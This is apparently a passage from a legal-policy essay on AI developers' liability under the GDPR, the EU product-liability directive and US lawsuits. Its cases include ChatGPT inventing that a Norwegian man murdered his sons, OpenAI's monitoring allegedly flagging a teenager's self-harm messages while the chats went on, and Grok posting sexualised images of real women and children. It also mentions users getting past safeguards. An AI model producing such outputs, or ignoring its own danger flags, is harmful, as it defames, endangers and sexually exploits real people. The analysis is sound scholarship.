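European data protection law requires a kind of control that developers find especially hard to achieve. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to questions containing the person's name, but this would also have blocked correct information about the person.

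A second complaint, in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it wrote that he had murdered two of his sons. The invented story included true details such as his home town. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had stopped telling the story after OpenAI connected it to web search, but argued that the false information might still be in the model.

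A filter like the one that stopped ChatGPT from printing "David Mayer" would have kept most readers from seeing the falsehood about Holmen. noyb argues that hiding a falsehood isn't the same as correcting it, and that a general warning about mistakes doesn't satisfy the law. OpenAI can reply that the law requires only reasonable steps, and that a model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit. Both points have some force. If the law accepted every filter as a correction, a company could leave any falsehood in its model as long as its own product didn't print it. But probably no large language model would meet a requirement to prove that no prompt could ever bring the falsehood back.

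The complaints are requests for an investigation, and their allegations aren't official findings. They also can't help companies with the same problem. The Munich court noted that the GDPR protects only natural persons, so the publisher had to rely on other law.

### What monitoring can prove

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company let the conversations continue.

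In its November answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use. A complaint and an answer only state each side's claims, so neither is evidence of what happened.

If the Raines' figures are right, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. Any single flag may be a false alarm, but if the monitoring system's percentages were well calibrated, at least about 21 of the 23 flags rated 90% or higher would have been correct. The Raines say that OpenAI's systems had detected a danger to one particular user, whereas Walters could show only that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made mistakes in general.

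The flags would bear on what OpenAI was able to do, even if the company objected that perhaps nobody read them and that a program's flag isn't the same as a person's knowledge. A system that can detect such messages can also, at least in principle, end a conversation or alert an employee. Whether OpenAI should have used it that way depends partly on how many harmless conversations it would have interrupted.

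Lawsuits like this might tempt companies to monitor less. The EU directive reduces that temptation. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product lacks the logs that the law requires. The claimant may have to prove less if the AI's technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult.

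Other rules protect companies that fix the faults they find. In California, a claimant can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. Similarly, the directive doesn't allow a court to call a product defective solely because a better version came out later. A developer can therefore fix a fault without admitting that the old version was unlawful, though its records may still show how long it knew about the fault.

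### Blaming the user

OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit relies partly on Adam's own actions. Several weeks later, Elon Musk blamed users much more broadly. Around the end of 2025, people on X had begun asking Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. Musk warned in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

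These outputs differ from a hallucination because the users wanted them. Those users deserve a large share of the blame, unlike Riehl, who had asked for an accurate summary. But xAI still shares the blame, as Zimmerman's remark about the pie implies. It offered the tool, decided which requests the tool would refuse, and let it post the results on a network that xAI's group owned.

xAI's next steps also undermined the idea that only users could prevent the images. On 9 January 2026 it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Within a week it announced that it had blocked Grok on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. If this worked, xAI could presumably have done it before the scandal. The requests were also easy to foresee, because people had been using other AI tools to make such images for years.

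After Musk's warning, the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission still opened investigations into the companies behind Grok that same month. The investigations are not findings that the companies broke the law. Blaming users is also a weaker defence here, because many of the people who used Grok to undress strangers only had to ask. It is a better defence when someone has worked hard to defeat a safeguard, like the father in the invented example who posed as a doctor to get the dose.
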